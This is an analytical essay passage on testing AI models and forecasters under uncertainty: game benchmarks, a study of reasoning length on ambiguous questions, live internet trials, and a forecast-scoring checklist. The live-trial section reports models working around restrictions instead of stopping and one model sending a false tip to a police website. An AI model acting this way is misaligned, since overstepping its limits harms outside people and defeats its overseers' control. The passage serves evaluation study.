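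A second difference is that the games are safe to explore. The model's instructions include "Your goal is to win", which implies that winning is possible. The game does not advance until the model makes a move, and some games offer an undo button. Trying everything once is a good way to learn such a game, but it is dangerous when a single mistake can be fatal, as when learning which mushrooms are edible. A high score therefore shows that a model can explore and learn, but not that it can recognize when exploring is too dangerous. Designers could test this by adding moves that permanently end the whole test and by including some games where the best choice is not to play.

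Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and considers the robustness of its abilities the key question. Mowshowitz's review of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, offers some support. He found that the newer model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what users wanted. Unlike a game, a user's request often comes with no signal that the goal has been reached.

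### Questions with no settled answer

In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) tried to test language models directly on Knightian uncertainty, using 79 items of four kinds that he or she wrote: one-off forecasts, invented situations, open-ended dilemmas, and contests with unpredictable opponents. The theory behind the test predicts that when people or machines cannot tell how reliable their evidence is, they should use one or two good clues and stop. Longer reasoning should then make their answers worse.

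Bogdan published the hypothesis and the standard for success before running the experiment. Seven models answered 45 items under five conditions, ranging from no written reasoning to unlimited written reasoning, which produced 7,875 responses. On the Knightian items, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of 7.7 to 25.5. It did not lower accuracy on comparison items with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable medium-sized and large models. Accuracy also dropped in the two leading commercial systems, but the evidence was less conclusive. The two weakest models showed no drop or an improvement.

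The result is some evidence against letting a model reason at length about every vague question. The meaning of "accuracy" is less clear here. Bogdan says that one example question, about a hospital with one ventilator and two patients who need it, has no settled answer, so any mark for it depends on the standard that the test's author chose. The items also concern ambiguity more than unawareness, because someone had to think of each situation to write it down. Bogdan's claim covers only uncertainty about how far to trust one's own prior beliefs, which is narrower than the label suggests.

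### Trials on the open internet

A live trial can produce events that nobody designed, but some of them may harm people outside the trial. In October 2026 Anthropic described such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and the company's own use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

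In one of these cases, which *Fortune* covered that month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable".

A typical evaluation has a short list of outcomes, such as completing the task, failing it or refusing it. A false message to the police fits none of them, and a test that counted only completed tasks might have recorded a workaround as a success. The delay suggests that the event was in the logs for weeks before anyone looked for it. The trial produced a surprise, but only someone checking for effects outside the task would have noticed it.

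Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like the distributor's contract with its partner, this firmly limits the harm, but it also removes the source of the surprises. On a simulated internet, a model can send a false tip to the police only if somebody has thought to build a police website. One compromise would be to let a model read real pages while a person approves every message it sends, but this assumes that reading is harmless and that the person understands what each message will do.

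A live trial without incidents is also limited evidence of safety, for the same reason that a run of ventures without ruin is. A model that completes 1,000 tasks without an incident could still cause incidents in 0.3 per cent of tasks, or 3,000 in a million.

### A checklist for the distributor

Suppose the distributor wants to try out two forecasting services for a year. It can learn more about how they cope with surprises if it does four things:

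1. Score their ranges for width as well as for how often they contain the result. A service could be right exactly 80 per cent of the time by giving four enormous ranges and then one absurd one. A common score for an 80 per cent range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result misses it, and lower is better. If 850 people buy bread, a range of 700 to 900 scores 200, while a range of 760 to 800 scores 40 + 10 × 50, or 540. If 780 people buy bread, the scores are 200 and 40.

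2. Record the events that fell outside the list. The distributor should write and date its list of possible disruptions before the year begins, and ask someone else to judge what was on it, since the author may decide afterwards that "supply problems" included floods. Forecasts that became meaningless belong in this record too. If 6 of the year's 40 important events were not on the list, the share is 15 per cent, though with so few events the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 29 per cent. That is still a better basis for next year's catch-all than a guess.

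3. Compare the results with a simple rule, such as assuming that each day's sales will match those of the same day last week. Equal division of a portfolio served this purpose for investors. ForecastBench's questions about prediction markets come with the current market price, so a forecaster can simply copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price, and that none had reliably beaten it. Two forecasters who tie on such questions may both be relying on the market.

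4. Measure losses as well as accuracy. If one service is wrong on 1 day in 100 and the mistake costs $1,000, while the other is wrong on 5 days and each mistake costs $20, the less accurate service is cheaper by $900. The expensive day may not come during the trial, in which case the first service will look better on both measures. The distributor should therefore also work out what it would have lost by following each service's advice on the day of a flood.
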